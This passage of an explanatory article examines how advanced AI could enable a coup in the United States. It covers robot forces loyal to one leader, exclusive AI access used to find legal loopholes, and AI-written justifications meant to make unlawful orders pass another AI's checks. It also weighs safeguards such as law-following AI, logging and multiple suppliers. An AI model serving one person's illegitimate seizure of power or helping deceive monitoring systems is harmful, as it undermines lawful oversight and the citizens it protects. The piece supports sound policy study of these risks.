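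The commanders obeyed the order to send troops, and any refusals came afterwards. The soldiers never removed the lawmakers, 190 of whom voted. Staff also got in the soldiers' way. For *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops*, Park (2026) interviewed a guard who had held on to two soldiers as they pushed past staff. It is unclear from the reports how much of the failure to remove the lawmakers was due to commanders who refused, soldiers who held back or staff who blocked the way.

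Half-hearted obedience still helped by giving lawmakers time to vote. A robot force loyal to one person would have acted without delay, and the vote might never have happened. Robots that reliably followed the law might have done better than the human commanders by refusing to leave their barracks.

Ten soldiers with unloaded guns also entered one of the election commission's complexes that night, and the court ruled that their arrival was enough to frighten an ordinary person. In the United States, soldiers would have to enter many separate county offices to gain the same control over vote records.

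### Finding weaknesses in the rules

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also argue that AI could help a leader weaken checks on his power without replacing any officials. A few people with exclusive access to much better AI than everyone else could use it to plan political strategy and find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. The leader could then dismantle those checks step by step, with a plausible excuse for each step.

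Many of the weaknesses in US law are already public, so better software would be more useful for combining them than for finding them, for example by working out which lawsuit in which county would delay a state past its certification deadline. Davidson told Filan that it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access alone would be enough for a coup. He thought a leader would mainly use that access for advice on how to get loyal AI into the government.

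Governors, courts and opposition lawyers could use AI to find the same weaknesses and close them. "AI-Enabled Coups", a 2025 paper, accepts that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had equally good AI. But it predicts that access will become more concentrated, because training the best systems is increasingly expensive and governments may take control of them for security reasons. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on one difficult science test. Even with so few leading companies, a president would find it hard to keep the best AI for himself.

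Forethought reports that an executive order gives parts of the government access to leading models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. This small head start would hardly matter in most years, but in 2028 only 36 days separate the election from the deadline for certifying electors. If the government received a much better model around election day, the incumbent's side could have an advantage for most of that period.

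Giving governors AI as capable as the federal government's also has limits. The AI could refute a false legal memo within minutes, but it could not help them stop a federal robot force.

### Reasons for doubt

Governments may adopt AI too slowly to replace officials soon. The authors accept that full automation won't come overnight, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. By then an agency would have to buy the systems, connect them to confidential files and learn to trust them with work that now takes years of training. Fully replacing the staff of even one department by 2029 seems unlikely. Slow adoption is much less reassuring about later presidents, and the authors argue that military competition could speed up adoption in the armed forces, where it would be most dangerous.

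AI systems might also refuse. Anthropic's published "constitution" for Claude instructs it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that the document does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the Defense Department. In a later dispute, the government gave Anthropic a label ordinarily reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in California and Washington, calling this retaliation. Other suppliers now know that setting conditions on military use can harm their business.

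Even a system that refused unlawful orders might have written Clark's letter. Drafting a letter is legal, and the system would have recognised that the letter was false only if it knew that investigators had found no significant fraud. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that make an unlawful order look lawful to another AI.

The logs AI systems keep are a better reason for optimism. Investigators pieced together the attempt to overturn the 2020 election from emails, officials' notes and testimony given months later. AI systems create records automatically and often write out their reasoning, so other software could search every request for signs of abuse. But according to Forethought, government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, and much of the riskiest work is classified. The records would also have to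 reach someone the president can't dismiss, and do so within the 74 days between the 2028 election and the inauguration.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He imagined two uncertain steps, each roughly 40 per cent likely, which would give 16 per cent. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a president or the head of an AI company might attempt a coup. The figure shows that he takes the possibility seriously, but it has little value as a forecast.

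### Requiring AI to follow the law

The safeguard that most directly addresses singular loyalty is to require AI systems to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed designing AI agents this way in *Law-Following AI* (2025), which defines agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argued in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that governments should verify that agents obey the law before giving them any official power.

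The rule would work best where the law is clear. A system could easily apply the law that a president's term ends at noon on 20 January or that a legislature can't replace electors after the vote. The rule would be much less useful for disputed questions, such as whether a two-term president is "eligible" to become vice president. The designers would have to decide how the system should read unclear law, and each option Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar discuss has a weakness. A system that followed the drafters' unstated intentions would give the drafters too much power. If it deferred to a committee, the committee could misuse it. If it interpreted the text for itself, it might accept a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

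Human judges disagree about obedience too. Prosecutors accused Yoon of ordering an aide to tell the foreign press that his martial law was legal. The trial court acquitted him on that charge, reasoning that presidential aides have to do their jobs even if an instruction rests on false information. The appeals court convicted him, ruling that officials need not follow unlawful instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*.

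*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal that AI agents should bear legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. If a government AI agent broke the law, a court would still need a person or agency to punish.

Filan raised the opposite worry, that AI might follow the law too closely. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and citizens of a dictatorship might not want an army that always enforces its laws. Davidson agreed that this was a real problem. A government that automates its military has to decide in advance which side the machines will support in a constitutional crisis, whereas today soldiers decide during the crisis. But when an incumbent has lost an election, the public would want the machines to obey existing law.

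### Logs, audits and several suppliers

Forethought's article proposes that Congress require agencies to log their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records. Software would report suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee or a special court. This would cost money and create a large store of sensitive records. Foreign spies would want to steal those records, and the government could use them to watch its staff. A president could also give an unlawful order openly, as Trump did when he pressed officials by phone and on Twitter, and the logs would then reveal nothing new.

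Congress would need people who can understand the logs. Forethought suggests giving more capacity to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, and better protecting national security whistleblowers who speak to lawmakers. But a Congress controlled by the president's party may not want to look at the logs, and in January 2029 the same members might be deciding whether to count electoral votes for his opponent.

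Buying from several independent companies would protect against a different danger, that the head of one AI company secretly makes its systems loyal to himself. Davidson suggested that one company's AI could control a military robot while another's could shut it down. This would cost more, and a mistaken shutdown in combat could kill soldiers. Using several suppliers would also do little against a president who openly demanded loyalty from all of them. If one refused, he could give its contract to a competitor that agreed, so having several might even help him.

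A limit on how many autonomous weapons one person can command would address open loyalty better. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest keeping the existing chain of command, so that a general could command large groups of machines only through human subordinates who could refuse. They also raise the possibility of banning the use of autonomous weapons against citizens at home. Both rules would slow the military down in an emergency, and they accept that rules with such drawbacks are harder to pass and easier for a power-hungry leader to remove. Forethought's later article similarly concedes that democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

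### What governments have adopted

Very little of this was in force in the United States before the 2026 midterms, according to Forethought. An executive order required government AI to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Autonomous weapons were subject only to a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. No specific rules covered general-purpose AI in the military. Presidents and their appointees control all these measures, so none would restrain an incumbent who wanted to drop them.

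Law-following AI was still mostly an academic project. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) describes it as three related concepts, the first of which is a "plausibly desirable" kind of AI.

In 2026 South Korea's legislature required the military to teach soldiers about the constitution so that they can recognise unlawful orders, according to Asia Today's *군 장병들, 비상계엄 등 상황서 위법명령 식별력 강화된다*. A proposed right to refuse such orders has moved more slowly because opposition lawmakers fear it would disrupt the chain of command, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense Ministry considers ways to enable troops to challenge unlawful orders*. Designers of military AI would face the same disagreement over whether it should be able to refuse unlawful orders.

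Democrats will control both chambers of the US Congress from January 2027, which gives them a reason to examine how the administration uses AI. They can hold hearings without the president's agreement, but binding rules would need his signature or enough votes to override a veto. Forethought suggests adding the rules to the annual defence and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass anyway and a president is less likely to veto over one provision.
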